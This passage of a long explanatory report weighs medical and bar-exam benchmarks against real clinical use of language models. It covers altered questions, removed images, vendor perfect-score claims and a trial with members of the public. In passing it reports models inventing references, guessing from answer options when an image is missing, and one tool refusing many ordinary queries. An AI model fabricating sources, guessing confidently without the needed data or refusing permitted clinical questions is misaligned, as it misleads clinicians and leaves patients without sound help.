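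However, the mismatch was almost entirely on the hard questions. Every configuration correctly answered all of the tenth of questions that candidates found easiest. At least half of the configurations were right on each question that at least 80% of candidates had answered correctly. A reader who assumed that these newer models could answer the exam questions people find easiest would have been right, whereas ChatGPT in 2023 had missed about a fifth of the school maths problems that nearly every adult could do. The simulation gave the same result on the easy questions, as one would expect from such high scores. This result doesn't show how the models would do on tasks too easy for an exam to include, such as noticing that two letters concern different patients.

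The models' mistakes were also similar to the candidates'. When a configuration answered wrongly, it chose the candidates' most popular wrong answer 64% of the time, close to the 65% the researchers expected if the models were drawn to each wrong option as strongly as people were. The models did not seem to rely on clumsy question-writing. Always choosing the longest option would have scored 35%, against 25% for guessing, but the models did only slightly better on questions whose answers such surface clues gave away, and that difference disappeared after adjusting for how easy those questions were for people.

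The figure of 0.40 is less certain than its narrow confidence interval suggests. García-Hidalgo and colleagues ran each configuration only once. The 12 configurations came from only two companies, so they are not 12 independent test-takers, and their shared errors make the models' ranking rougher. The correlation was 0.31 with only the GPT configurations. The simulation rules out a uniform advantage, but not every theory in which people and models share one scale of difficulty. Healthcademia, which funded the study, runs its own medical chatbot, which scored 80%, but the researchers excluded it from the comparison.

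### Replacing the right answer with "none of the other answers"

A multiple-choice question lists the right answer among its options, but a doctor seeing a patient has no list guaranteed to contain it. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) sampled 100 MedQA questions and replaced the right answer in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct in 68 of them. Six models answered the original and altered versions of those 68 questions, reasoning step by step.

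| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

A model that reasons could still do worse on the altered version, although Bedi and colleagues argue that it should do equally well on both because the medicine hasn't changed. Many exam questions ask for the most appropriate next step, so a candidate only has to find the best of four options. In the altered version, the candidate has to rule out the other three. In the example that Bedi and colleagues print, the correct answer was "Reassurance", and a cautious doctor who no longer saw that option might well order a test. No doctors took the altered questions, so nobody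 knows how far their scores would have fallen. The clinician rejected 32 questions, which suggests that the substitution often left the right answer in doubt.

The differences between the models are more informative, since all six answered the same 68 questions. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each got 63 of the original questions right. On the altered versions, DeepSeek-R1 got 57 right and Gemini got 40. Anyone choosing between them by their MedQA scores would have missed a large difference in how they behave when the expected answer is missing.

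The two models whose scores fell least, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, were also the only two trained to reason at length before answering. Most leading models now work this way, so the drops for GPT-4o and Llama are a poor guide to current systems. But with only 68 questions, the estimates are imprecise. The confidence interval for DeepSeek-R1's drop runs from about 3 to 19 points.

### Harder versions for newer models in 2026

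Newer models still have this problem. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) put questions in groups that shared one pool of answers, then removed the correct answers to some questions, which a model should then decline to answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash did this best of 11 models, but on MedXpertQA-MM, a set of difficult medical questions with images, it still answered 54% of the questions whose correct answers had been removed. This task is harder than the one Bedi and colleagues set, so comparing the two results doesn't show whether models have improved.

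In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on questions from Polish exams for doctors, dentists, pharmacists and laboratory specialists. They altered the questions in four ways. Some had "none of the answers is correct" as the right option, some asked for every true statement in a list, some had several correct options, and some had no options. The best model, Qwen3.5-122B, scored 28 points lower on the altered questions in English and 31 points lower in Polish. They found little sign that the models had seen the original questions in training, so memorization probably doesn't explain the drop.

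Part of the drop comes from stricter marking. On the questions with several correct statements, a model got no credit unless it identified exactly the right set. If its errors were independent, a model that judged each statement correctly 94% of the time would get all five statements in a list right only 73% of the time, so its score would be 21 points lower even though it knew just as much.

Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the answer options and asked models to answer in their own words. Another language model compared each answer with the official one. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Every model scored lower, and the two with the largest drops were versions of MedGemma, which Google built for medicine.

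Doctors don't choose from four options when they see a patient, so the open-ended format is closer to practice, and a fall of 31 points is a good reason not to quote a multiple-choice score as a diagnostic success rate. But many exam questions make little sense without their options. "Which of the following is the best next step?" may have several good answers, only one of which is marked correct. When Lasik and colleagues asked medical experts to check open-ended answers, the experts rejected the question as invalid in 167 of 1,200 cases. They also found answers that addressed a reasonable reading of the question but not the one the examiners intended.

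The effect of removing the answer options also depends on how the answers are marked. In a 2023 study by Kung and colleagues, physicians graded ChatGPT's answers, and it did about as well without the options as with them. When unclear answers counted as wrong, it scored 45%, 54% and 62% on the three steps of the US licensing exam without options, and 36%, 57% and 56% with them.

*Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of such tests, warns that they can be clinically unrealistic. Doctors never have to choose "none of the other answers", though they regularly have to recognise that the obvious diagnoses don't fit. The altered questions are therefore best at exposing a tendency to pick something from the list when nothing on it is right. Subtracting 9 or 38 points from an exam score does not make it more realistic.

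### Taking away or swapping the image

Leading models can now view images, so image questions no longer need to be left out. *Evaluating the Efficacy of ChatGPT in Navigating the Spanish Medical Residency Entrance* found that in 2023, GPT-4 got 87% of the text questions on the Spanish medical exam right, but only 26% of the image questions in English and 13% in Spanish. Guessing among four options would get about 25%. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* found that four later models scored between 95.6% and 97.2% overall on 793 questions from Japan's medical licensing exam. Three of the four still did significantly worse on image questions than on text questions, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did about equally well on both.

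A model can answer an image question correctly without using the image. García-Hidalgo and colleagues supplied the images for the medical exam, where the models got 89.9% of the image questions and 96.6% of the other questions right. For the nursing and pharmacy exams, they withheld the images, and the models still got 71.2% of the image questions right, compared with 95.1% of the others. The gap between 89.9% and 71.2% doesn't measure how much the images helped, because the exams were different and each had only 24 image questions. But the 71.2% score does show that the models could answer many of these questions without seeing the image.

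In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft tested GPT-5 on questions from two medical journals, the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM) and JAMA, rather than from licensing exams. When they removed the images, GPT-5's score fell from 81% to 68% on the NEJM questions but only from 87% to 83% on the JAMA ones. They also selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. GPT-5 got 66% of these right with the image and 38% without it. Guessing among the five options would score 20%.

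The extra 18 points seem to have come from the answer options. When Gu and colleagues replaced the four wrong answers with irrelevant ones from other questions, GPT-5's score without the image fell to exactly 20%. Familiar combinations of options had apparently helped it guess, perhaps because it had seen the questions before or because some diagnoses are correct more often than others.

It is reasonable for an exam candidate to guess, and the models were instructed to reply only with one of the options. GPT-4o usually refused to answer without the image, as a patient would want, and so scored 3%. A model scores higher on this test by guessing than by pointing out that the image is missing, so developers who train models to do well on such tests could make them less safe.

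Another experiment tests more directly whether models use the image. Gu and colleagues replaced the images in 40 questions with ones that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 52%, and three other leading models lost between 24 and 34 percentage points. The researchers acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to interpret. Still, a radiologist who gave the usual answer when the scan showed something different would be dangerous, and the original score did not reveal this weakness.

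Some results in the same paper are more favourable to the models than its title suggests. When Gu and colleagues shuffled the options but kept the image, GPT-5's score rose from 66% to 71%. Replacing all the wrong options with irrelevant ones raised it to 91%. The order of the options affected these models mainly when they had no image. Gu and colleagues also accept that newer models did better than older ones even under the altered conditions, so rising scores reflected some real improvement.

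### Right answers with wrong reasons

An exam gives full marks for a correct choice, however the candidate reached it. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) asked four small, freely available models to explain why they accepted or rejected each option in 108 questions from the Spanish medical exam. On 13% to 38% of the questions they got right, the models rejected at least one wrong option for a mistaken reason. Their stated confidence was no lower in those cases, so it would not have helped a user spot the bad reasoning.

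Larger models appear to do better. In the study by García-Hidalgo and colleagues, a language model acting as judge rated 92% of GPT-5.2's explanations for correct answers as faithful, and found a false statement in only two of 238. But no clinician checked its judgments. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* tested GPT-5 on a postgraduate orthopaedics exam. The model scored above the average for senior trainees, and its reasoning was usually good when its answer was right. However, a third of the references it supplied were invented or misrepresented their source, even in correct answers.

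Invented references matter most when a doctor is supposed to check the model's work. The doctor loses time if they look for an article that doesn't exist, and may change a treatment because of it if they don't look. Invented precedents pose a similar risk in court, and multiple-choice marking can't detect either.

### Knowledge that doctors need

The questions still test things a doctor has to know, and Kane's point that a low scorer probably lacks something essential applies to software too. Elkin and colleagues tested Llama 2 13B, a small model from Meta, which got 33% of the text questions right on Step 1 and under half on the other two steps. Those scores are too low to trust it with questions about medication. A model that scores 95% doesn't have that weakness, which is worth establishing before anyone tries it on harder work.

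Once several models have near-perfect scores, it is hard to tell from the scores which model is better. In the Spanish study, GPT-5.2 scored 93.8% at low reasoning effort and 94.8% at high effort, on one run each. Some of the remaining errors may be in the answer key. When teaching staff answered the same questions, they agreed with the official answer on 97% of the medical questions but only 88% of the psychology questions.

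The ranking of AI systems can also change with the task. eMarketer's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* describes a study in Nature Medicine in which Gemini led on licensing exam questions with 97.4%. In open-ended medical conversations designed to resemble real ones, GPT scored 88.0%, Gemini 79.3% and Claude 77.0%. A hospital that chose by exam score would have picked Gemini, even though GPT scored almost nine points higher on the task closer to talking with a patient.

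## Perfect scores in product announcements by OpenEvidence and Descrybe

The Nature Medicine study that ranked Gemini first on exam questions and GPT first in conversation also tested two AI tools built for doctors. Both scored below all three general-purpose models. One was OpenEvidence, a free, ad-funded search engine that answers clinical questions from medical journals. Its developer had announced a perfect score on the USMLE ten months before the study appeared.

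### The 100% of August 2025

OpenEvidence announced that it had built the first AI in history to score "a perfect 100%" on the USMLE. According to a note on methods below the announcement, the company tested the system on the official sample questions that Kung and colleagues had used to test ChatGPT, not on the actual exam. By then the questions had been public for more than three years, and Kung and colleagues' spreadsheets for more than two. The company does not mention checking whether its system had already seen them.

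It also left out every question with an image. Elkin and colleagues found some visual component in about a quarter of the questions in the Step 1 sample. Yet the announcement promises an explanation of "every single question" on an official exam.

The company marked the answers itself, using the official key with two changes. One was a harmless correction of a recording error in a spreadsheet. The other overruled the official answer to a Step 3 question involving the antidepressant Wellbutrin. Seven independent psychiatrists agreed with the system's answer, and the company argues that the drug's official label supports it too. That answer may well be right, but without the change the score would have been one question short of perfect. The company describes no similar review of the questions on which its system agreed with the key, and reviewing only the disagreements can raise a score but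 never lower it.

The announcement also does not establish that the system tested was the one doctors were using. Daniel Nadler, OpenEvidence's founder, said the company had spent six months training a more advanced reasoning model, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence AI scores 100% on USMLE as company launches free explanation model*. The company released a tool with the score that explains exam answers to medical students. Nadler agreed that a USMLE score was not the best way to judge OpenEvidence in clinical use, and called the result "strictly applicable" to helping future doctors prepare for the exam.

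The test is a fairly direct measure for that purpose, since students practise on exactly such questions, although someone would still have to check the explanations. But the announcement also describes hundreds of thousands of clinicians using OpenEvidence for "high-stakes clinical decisions", and a reader could easily assume that the tool those clinicians use scored 100%.

OpenEvidence's lead over competitors was small. Nadler told Fierce Healthcare that OpenAI's GPT-5 got 97% in OpenEvidence's own evaluation. A rival called Pathway had claimed 96% earlier that year and said it outperformed OpenEvidence.

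### An independent test of the product doctors use

Eric Oermann's laboratory at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, tested OpenEvidence as doctors see it, through a web browser. Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, posted the first results in December. Nature Medicine published a much-revised version on 12 June 2026. The other clinical tool was UpToDate Expert AI, from the publisher Wolters Kluwer. Neither company offered the team an API, a connection through which software can send questions automatically. The researchers therefore had to type in every question by hand, as Oermann told Palmer (2026), in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*

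The study used three sets of questions. The first was 500 items from MedQA. The second was 500 prompts from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations, in which a model writes the next reply and a grader checks it against criteria that physicians helped set. The third was 100 real queries that NYU clinicians had put to the hospital's private version of GPT during routine care. Twelve American physicians rated the answers to this third set without knowing which system had written them. Each answer had three raters, who scored it from 1 to 4 on correctness, completeness, safety and clarity.

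The exam and HealthBench figures below come from eMarketer, and the physicians' ratings come from the *Peer Review File* that Nature Medicine published with the paper.

| System | MedQA | HealthBench | Clinicians' queries (average out of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3% | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | between 89.6% and 97.4% | 88.0% | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | between 89.6% and 97.4% | 77.0% | 3.52 |
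| Google AI Overview | not tested | not tested | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6% | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3% | 3.17 |

The researchers gave OpenEvidence the 500 MedQA questions in September 2025, a month after the company announced its 100%. OpenEvidence got 52 wrong, and Gemini got 13 wrong. OpenEvidence's result doesn't strictly conflict with the announced score, because the questions were different and the system may have been too. But anyone who thought the perfect score described the free product would have expected far fewer than 52 mistakes.

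All 12 physicians ranked the three general-purpose models above the two clinical tools. Google AI Overview, the summary that appears automatically above search results, did about as well as the clinical tools. UpToDate refused to answer 19% of the queries, compared with 1–3% for most of the others.

The physicians often disagreed about individual answers, usually by a single point. Their agreement was between 0.10 and 0.20 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Each system's average comes from 300 assessments, so the ranking is more stable than any one rating. The physicians' assessments showed no significant differences in harmful or invented content, but 100 queries are too few to rule out differences in rare, serious errors.

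The researchers concluded that OpenEvidence's weakness was "communication, not knowledge", because its lowest score, 2.84, was for clarity. The physicians' comments on low-scoring answers don't fit this conclusion well. The researchers counted 13 complaints that OpenEvidence was disorganised, 15 that it was incomplete and 12 that it had left out information critical to safety. Each general-purpose model received between two and four complaints about missing safety information. These counts are only a rough guide, because comments were optional and the researchers sorted them into categories afterwards.

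### Which objections survive

Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that OpenEvidence called on Nature Medicine to retract the paper and apologise. Many of the company's criticisms resembled those of an anonymous reviewer, who had found "fundamental flaws" in the first version, which contained only the MedQA and HealthBench results.

Both the company and the reviewer raised contamination as an objection, since MedQA and HealthBench are public and the general-purpose models may have trained on them. Nadler told Palmer that OpenEvidence had made an "active choice" not to train on them. The possibility of contamination is a sound reason to distrust the size of the MedQA gap, but it doesn't show that contamination caused the gap. Contamination also can't explain the physicians' ratings, because NYU's queries had never been public. The researchers added those queries in response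 to the reviewer and Nature Medicine's editor. Peer review is meant to prompt additions like this, though OpenEvidence has presented the late addition as a mark against the paper.

The objection also applies to OpenEvidence's own claim, because the sample exam and its answers were public before HealthBench existed. In *Benchmark bickering*, Adam Kucharski asks whether anyone would have dismissed the exam as unrepresentative if the tool had done badly on it.

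The criticism of HealthBench is stronger. OpenAI built the test, and the researchers at first used only an OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, as the grader. The reviewer called this "epistemic circularity", meaning that a model could gain marks for resembling the system that judged it. The researchers replaced GPT-4.1 with a majority vote among GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They were comparing these same three models with the clinical tools, so the change reduced any bias towards OpenAI but not towards general-purpose models as a group. OpenEvidence also said that it had scored 20% lower on one example for omitting a particular email header. In their final reply, the researchers agreed to treat HealthBench as supplementary and the physicians' ratings as their main evidence. Readers have reason to do the same, and to give little weight to the gap between 62.6% and 88.0%.

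Between the two versions of the paper, the researchers replaced the general-purpose models with newer ones, which they tested in February 2026, but kept the clinical tools' MedQA and HealthBench answers from September to November 2025. When the reviewer raised this, they replied that they had used the most up-to-date models "when possible", which did not fully resolve the problem. The general-purpose models had the advantage of being tested three to five months later on those two tests. The researchers tested every system on the clinicians' queries in February 2026, which is another reason to prefer that comparison.

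They had a better answer to the complaint that they had queried the clinical tools through a browser and the other models through APIs. Hidden instructions in a web page may well change a tool's answers, but doctors get those instructions too. The researchers also declined to make all the answers the same length, because clinicians have to deal with the length and layout of what they read. That was the right decision for readers choosing a product. The general-purpose models' scores need more caution, because a doctor who opens an ordinary chatbot may not get the settings used through the API.

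UpToDate's owner objected that nobody could reproduce the test of real queries, and OpenEvidence objected that the researchers had not explained how they chose the queries. The replies to reviewers describe a sample of 100 anonymous queries. The paper includes the scoring guide and some examples, but not the full set. Publishing the set would let others check whether the selection was biased, but it would also let developers train on the queries. A third party could instead check the queries privately, without releasing them to developers.

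OpenEvidence also alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest. It said the researchers had asked for an API to power a competing in-house product, and that the paper "coincidentally appeared" after the company refused. Oermann replied that the team had disclosed its relevant interests as its institution and the journal required. A competing product would be a reason to examine closely how the team picked the queries, but it would not explain why 12 physicians who didn't know which system they were rating all preferred the same three systems.

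The paper's title is still too broad. The reviewer had objected to drawing conclusions about whole categories from two clinical tools and three general-purpose models, and the researchers removed their grouped statistics. But they called the final version "General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks". In Marginal Revolution's *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks* (2026), the economics blogger found the result unsurprising. The blogger also called the more general version of the point, for which two products are weak evidence, a big reason why their grant programme quickly rejects many proposals.

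### Two tests that favoured the clinical tools

Palmer reports that three days after the paper came out, OpenEvidence approached another group of researchers about a new comparison. Less than two weeks later the group, led by Jean Feng of the University of California, San Francisco, posted its results. Physicians had compared answers to more than 600 questions from OpenEvidence's users and rated OpenEvidence above three general-purpose models on all five measures, including accuracy. The company supplied the questions, helped collect the data and paid the physicians, who did not know which system had written each answer.

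Both this result and NYU's are hard to dismiss because the ratings were blind. The most likely explanation for the conflict is that the questions differed. Oermann told Palmer that NYU's clinicians tended to ask GPT short questions, while the questions in Feng's study were far longer. Each study sampled people who already used one of the competing systems and had presumably learned what to ask it.

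A third group, made up of researchers at Stanford, Harvard and a network called ARISE, built NOHARM, a test of whether AI advice could injure patients. Its questions came from more than 1,000 real requests for a specialist's opinion, rather than from either company's users. In results from July 2026, four clinical tools, including OpenEvidence, made severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for the general-purpose models. The differences among the clinical tools were small enough to be due to chance, but Doximity, a competitor of OpenEvidence, still advertised that it had come out ahead.

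Lazarus (2026) reports in *A new medical AI study found the same flaw in OpenEvidence, OpenAI* that 76.6% of harmful errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a necessary step. A multiple-choice exam can hardly detect such omissions, because the necessary step is already listed among the options.

Nadler dismissed the NOHARM study in an email to Lazarus as "not even peer-reviewed", although the comparison that OpenEvidence had just helped to organise had not been peer-reviewed either.

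### Darwin's 660 out of 660

In July 2026 Nadler told Palmer that OpenEvidence would give researchers API access case by case, as long as they didn't use multiple-choice benchmarks or tests that some models had memorised. In early September the company announced that its new model, Darwin, had answered all 660 questions correctly on MedQA, which is multiple-choice and public. It called MedQA "a fully-independent medical AI benchmark", according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI*. OpenEvidence ran the test itself, using questions written by others. It also reported that Darwin had beaten its rivals on three other benchmarks, including NOHARM.

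TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models* gives rivals' MedQA scores of 99.7% for Claude Fable 5, 99.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 99.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If they answered the same 660 questions, they missed about two, five and six. When two equally good models differ on only two questions, there is a 50% chance that the same one gets both right. Darwin's lead over Claude is therefore no evidence that it has more medical knowledge.

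Even a perfect score leaves some uncertainty. If a model's true error rate is *p* and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets *n* questions right in a row is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

For 660 questions, the chance of a perfect score falls to 5% when the error rate *p* is about 0.45%. A perfect score is therefore compatible with a model that gets one similar question in 220 wrong. A model that is right 99.7% of the time, like Claude in this test, would have about a one in seven chance of a perfect score. A company that tried five such models, or five independent versions of one, would have a slightly better than even chance of at least one perfect score. Nothing suggests that OpenEvidence did this, but a buyer who sees only the best score can't tell whether it did.

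The choice of questions also affects the score. Darwin answered only about half as many questions as MedQA's standard English test set contains. A developer may have good reasons to use fewer, such as removing questions with wrong or outdated answers. With those questions included, a model can score 100% only by matching the mistakes, which would be more worrying than missing a few questions. But once the developer removes them, the score depends on who decided which answers were mistaken, and whether they decided before seeing the model's answers.

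OpenEvidence offered Darwin as a research preview to institutional partners and researchers, so most doctors couldn't use it. Ordinary users got a different default model, Osler, which answers in under five seconds. The summary of *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026) puts Darwin's 100% in the same sentence as the launch of three models that are free to clinicians. The sentence is accurate, but a hurried reader could easily credit the free models with the score.

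OpenEvidence cautioned that the benchmarks test models working alone, while doctors use its products to aid their own judgement. It said a good answer is one that helps a physician make a better decision. By that standard, 660 correct answers are weak evidence of how well any of its products works.

### Descrybe's perfect bar score

In March 2026, the legal research company Descrybe similarly announced that its system had scored 100% on multiple-choice questions from the bar exam. Descrybe ran the test itself, and reported competitors' scores and a measure of "overconfidence" alongside its own result.

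These questions make up only half of the bar exam, and even the full exam doesn't test whether a candidate can find real precedents, which is what people use legal research tools for.

The rivals' scores depend on how the vendor ran their systems. In Martínez's tests, changing the instructions alone moved GPT-4's multiple-choice score by almost nine percentage points. A vendor that spent months refining the instructions for its own product, but gave its competitors' systems the questions without any instructions, could create a gap of that size without misreporting any answers.

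Measuring overconfidence is useful because a lawyer can check an answer more closely if the system signals doubt. A system is usually called overconfident when it is more certain than its accuracy justifies. But a system that gets every question right can't be overconfident on that test, even if it expresses complete certainty every time. The measure can therefore help readers assess the rivals, which made mistakes, but it provides almost no evidence of how Descrybe's system behaves when it is wrong. To find that out, Descrybe would need questions hard enough for its own system to get some wrong.

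### What a buyer can infer

A hospital or law firm can conclude from these announcements that each system probably has the basic knowledge the exam questions cover, even though its maker chose and marked the test. But having this knowledge no longer distinguishes one product from another, because several general-purpose models that anyone can buy score within a few questions of 100%.

A vendor's claim to be ahead of its rivals deserves less weight. Pathway came first in the ranking it publicised. Doximity's own survey, *Physician Ratings of Clinical AI Tools* (2026), covers 1,315 comparisons in which physicians put their own questions to its assistant, DoxGPT, and to a competing tool. Those with a preference chose DoxGPT more than twice as often as the competing tool. But in 67% of the comparisons, physicians described the answer they preferred as nearly the same as the other or only a bit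 better.

The vendors could have got these results without cheating, because each one decides which test to run, which version of its product to enter, how to treat disputed answers and whether to publish at all. A company that makes these choices in its own favour, within reason, will usually come first. Vendors can also limit independent testing by refusing API access, as the NYU and NOHARM researchers both found.

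A buyer can correct for much of this by collecting a few hundred questions from its own staff, putting them to the versions it would receive, and having colleagues rate the answers blind. The NYU and Feng studies conflict, which suggests that the best product may differ between hospitals, or even between tasks. Adam Rodman, a physician who studies medical AI, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups, such as a drug dose, but takes tricky cases to a general-purpose model.

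Such a test would also show what kinds of mistakes a product makes. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test of triage*, found that when OpenEvidence misjudged how urgently patients needed care, it tended to overestimate the urgency. Overestimating costs money and lengthens waits, but it is much safer than sending an emergency home. A hospital could plan around a tendency it knew about, but it couldn't learn of one from a perfect exam score, which contains no mistakes.

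## The Oxford trial of chatbots with members of the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) tested how much chatbots help members of the public. The clinicians whose queries NYU used to compare AI tools knew which facts about a patient were worth typing in, but someone at home with a bad headache has to guess. The randomised trial was led from the University of Oxford and had 1,298 British adult participants.

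### Ten scenarios and four groups

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios in which a person falls ill and has to decide whether to seek care. The illnesses included a common cold, gallstones, a blood clot in the lung and a subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is bleeding around the brain. Each scenario described the person's symptoms, daily life and medical history, along with irrelevant details, so participants had to work out what mattered. The doctors revised each scenario until they all agreed on the right level of care. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, then listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

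The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each used a different chatbot: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group used whatever they normally use at home, which for most people meant a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios between August and October 2024, and each group produced 600 responses.

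For each scenario, participants chose one of five levels of care: looking after themselves, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, the emergency department or an ambulance. They also named every medical condition they thought relevant, and got credit if at least one was on the doctors' list.

### What the models knew and what people concluded

Bean and colleagues also gave the full scenarios and the same two questions directly to the models, without any participant involved.

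| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one when chatting with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one afterwards | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

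The control group did better than all three chatbot groups at naming conditions. Its odds of naming a relevant one were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13), which implies that a little under half of the control group succeeded. It was also more likely to name the most dangerous possibilities. Chatbot users were significantly worse at naming conditions, although the paper's abstract describes them as "no better than the control group" on both questions.

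The four groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right level of care. Overall, 43% of the choices were right, compared with 20% for random guessing. People tended to underestimate how urgently they needed help, with or without a chatbot.

Most coverage of the trial focused on the fall from 95% to about a third. Some of that fall may come from the scoring, which did not penalize wrong guesses, so a longer list was more likely to include a match. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, and a model asked for every relevant condition may well name more.

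The gap was much smaller in the scoring for level of care, which doesn't have this problem. The models alone were right 56% of the time on average, and Llama 3 alone was not significantly better than the people who used it. The models could usually name the illness but often misjudged its urgency. Danielle Bitterman, who studies how patients use AI at Mass General Brigham, suggested a reason in a New York Times report that The Star carried as *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026): models train on many textbooks and case reports, but on much less of the open-ended decision-making that doctors learn through experience.

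Other studies have also found that models are only moderately good at judging urgency. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies and found accuracies of 58% to 76% for language models and 47% to 62% for people without medical training. With a difference that small, a model could improve people's decisions only modestly even if they followed all its advice.

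### How correct suggestions got lost

The models named a relevant condition 95% of the time when given the whole scenario, but mentioned one in only about 69% of conversations with participants. To find out why, the researchers read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed. Seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in reply to a question from the model, but the other nine never did.

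One participant in the gallstones scenario told Command R+ about severe stomach pains that had lasted an hour, but not where the pain was or how often it came. The chatbot suggested indigestion. The scenario contained the missing details, but the participant apparently didn't realise that they mattered.

The models also made mistakes. In two conversations they gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones as the participant supplied more detail. In two others they focused on a single term that wasn't central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". In one conversation, a model gave a participant in Britain an incomplete American phone number and also advised calling Australia's emergency number.

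In the best-known example, two people worked from the same scenario, about bleeding around the brain. One told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and eyes that hurt in the light. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and recommended painkillers and rest in a dark room. The other described the same symptoms but added that the headache had come on suddenly and was the worst they had ever had. GPT-4o told that person to go to the emergency room.

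"Very, very small words make very big differences," Andrew Bean, the lead author, told the New York Times. But "suddenly" matters to a doctor, because a severe headache that starts suddenly is a warning sign of bleeding. It was reasonable for GPT-4o to treat the second message as more alarming. Its mistake was to reassure the first person, who had reported a severe headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The second reply mentioned meningitis as a possible cause of those symptoms. GPT-4o could also have asked the first person how the headache began.

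The larger loss came after the chatbot had made a correct suggestion. About 69% of conversations contained a relevant condition, but fewer than 35% of participants named one afterwards, so roughly half of those who had seen a correct suggestion didn't use it. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct. Of the conditions participants then named, 38.7% were correct, little better than if they had picked at random from the chatbot's suggestions.

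An earlier German trial removed the first kind of loss, because the researchers entered the symptoms themselves and participants could not leave any out. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 600 people to judge how urgent a case was, before and after they saw advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checking app. People who saw ChatGPT's advice were right 54.8% of the time before and 54.2% after. Those who saw Ada's improved from 53.2% to 64.5%.

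The result for Ada shows that people without medical training can benefit from software's advice. The result for ChatGPT could mean that people ignored good advice or that the advice was no better than their own judgement, and we can't tell which from the averages. The trial took place in March 2024, so the model it tested is now old.

Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the chatbot could offer. Two talked about the chatbot as if it were a person when explaining their choices, and one said "the AI seemed pretty confident". Others did well, including one with the kidney stone scenario who reached the right conclusion after redirecting Llama 3 when it misread the symptoms.

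In a survey after the task, Bean and colleagues found that people who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes. These people had done worse than the control group at naming conditions and no better at choosing care, but nobody had told them their results.

### Two cheaper tests

A trial with 1,298 people is slower and more expensive than running a set of exam questions, so Bean and colleagues checked whether two cheaper tests would have revealed the same problems. They added both checks after registering their plan for the main trial.

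For the first check, the researchers selected 236 MedQA questions that mentioned the conditions in the ten scenarios. The models usually scored above 60%, the approximate pass mark. For every combination of model and scenario, the model's exam score was higher than the share of participants who named a relevant condition. In several cases a model scored over 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users named one.

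It is unsurprising that scores differed between two such different tasks. The more serious problem is that the exam scores were largely uncorrelated with users' results, so they couldn't be used to predict which scenarios users would find difficult. But the check was small, with only six questions on tinnitus and ten on bleeding around the brain, so a single answer could change the score on one of these topics by 10 to 17 percentage points. A larger set of questions might have revealed a weak relationship.

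The second check replaced the participants with simulated patients. GPT-4o played a patient with no medical knowledge, read the scenario, consulted one of the three chatbots and answered the same two questions. Across 300 conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, compared with about a third for the human participants, and chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, compared with 43%.

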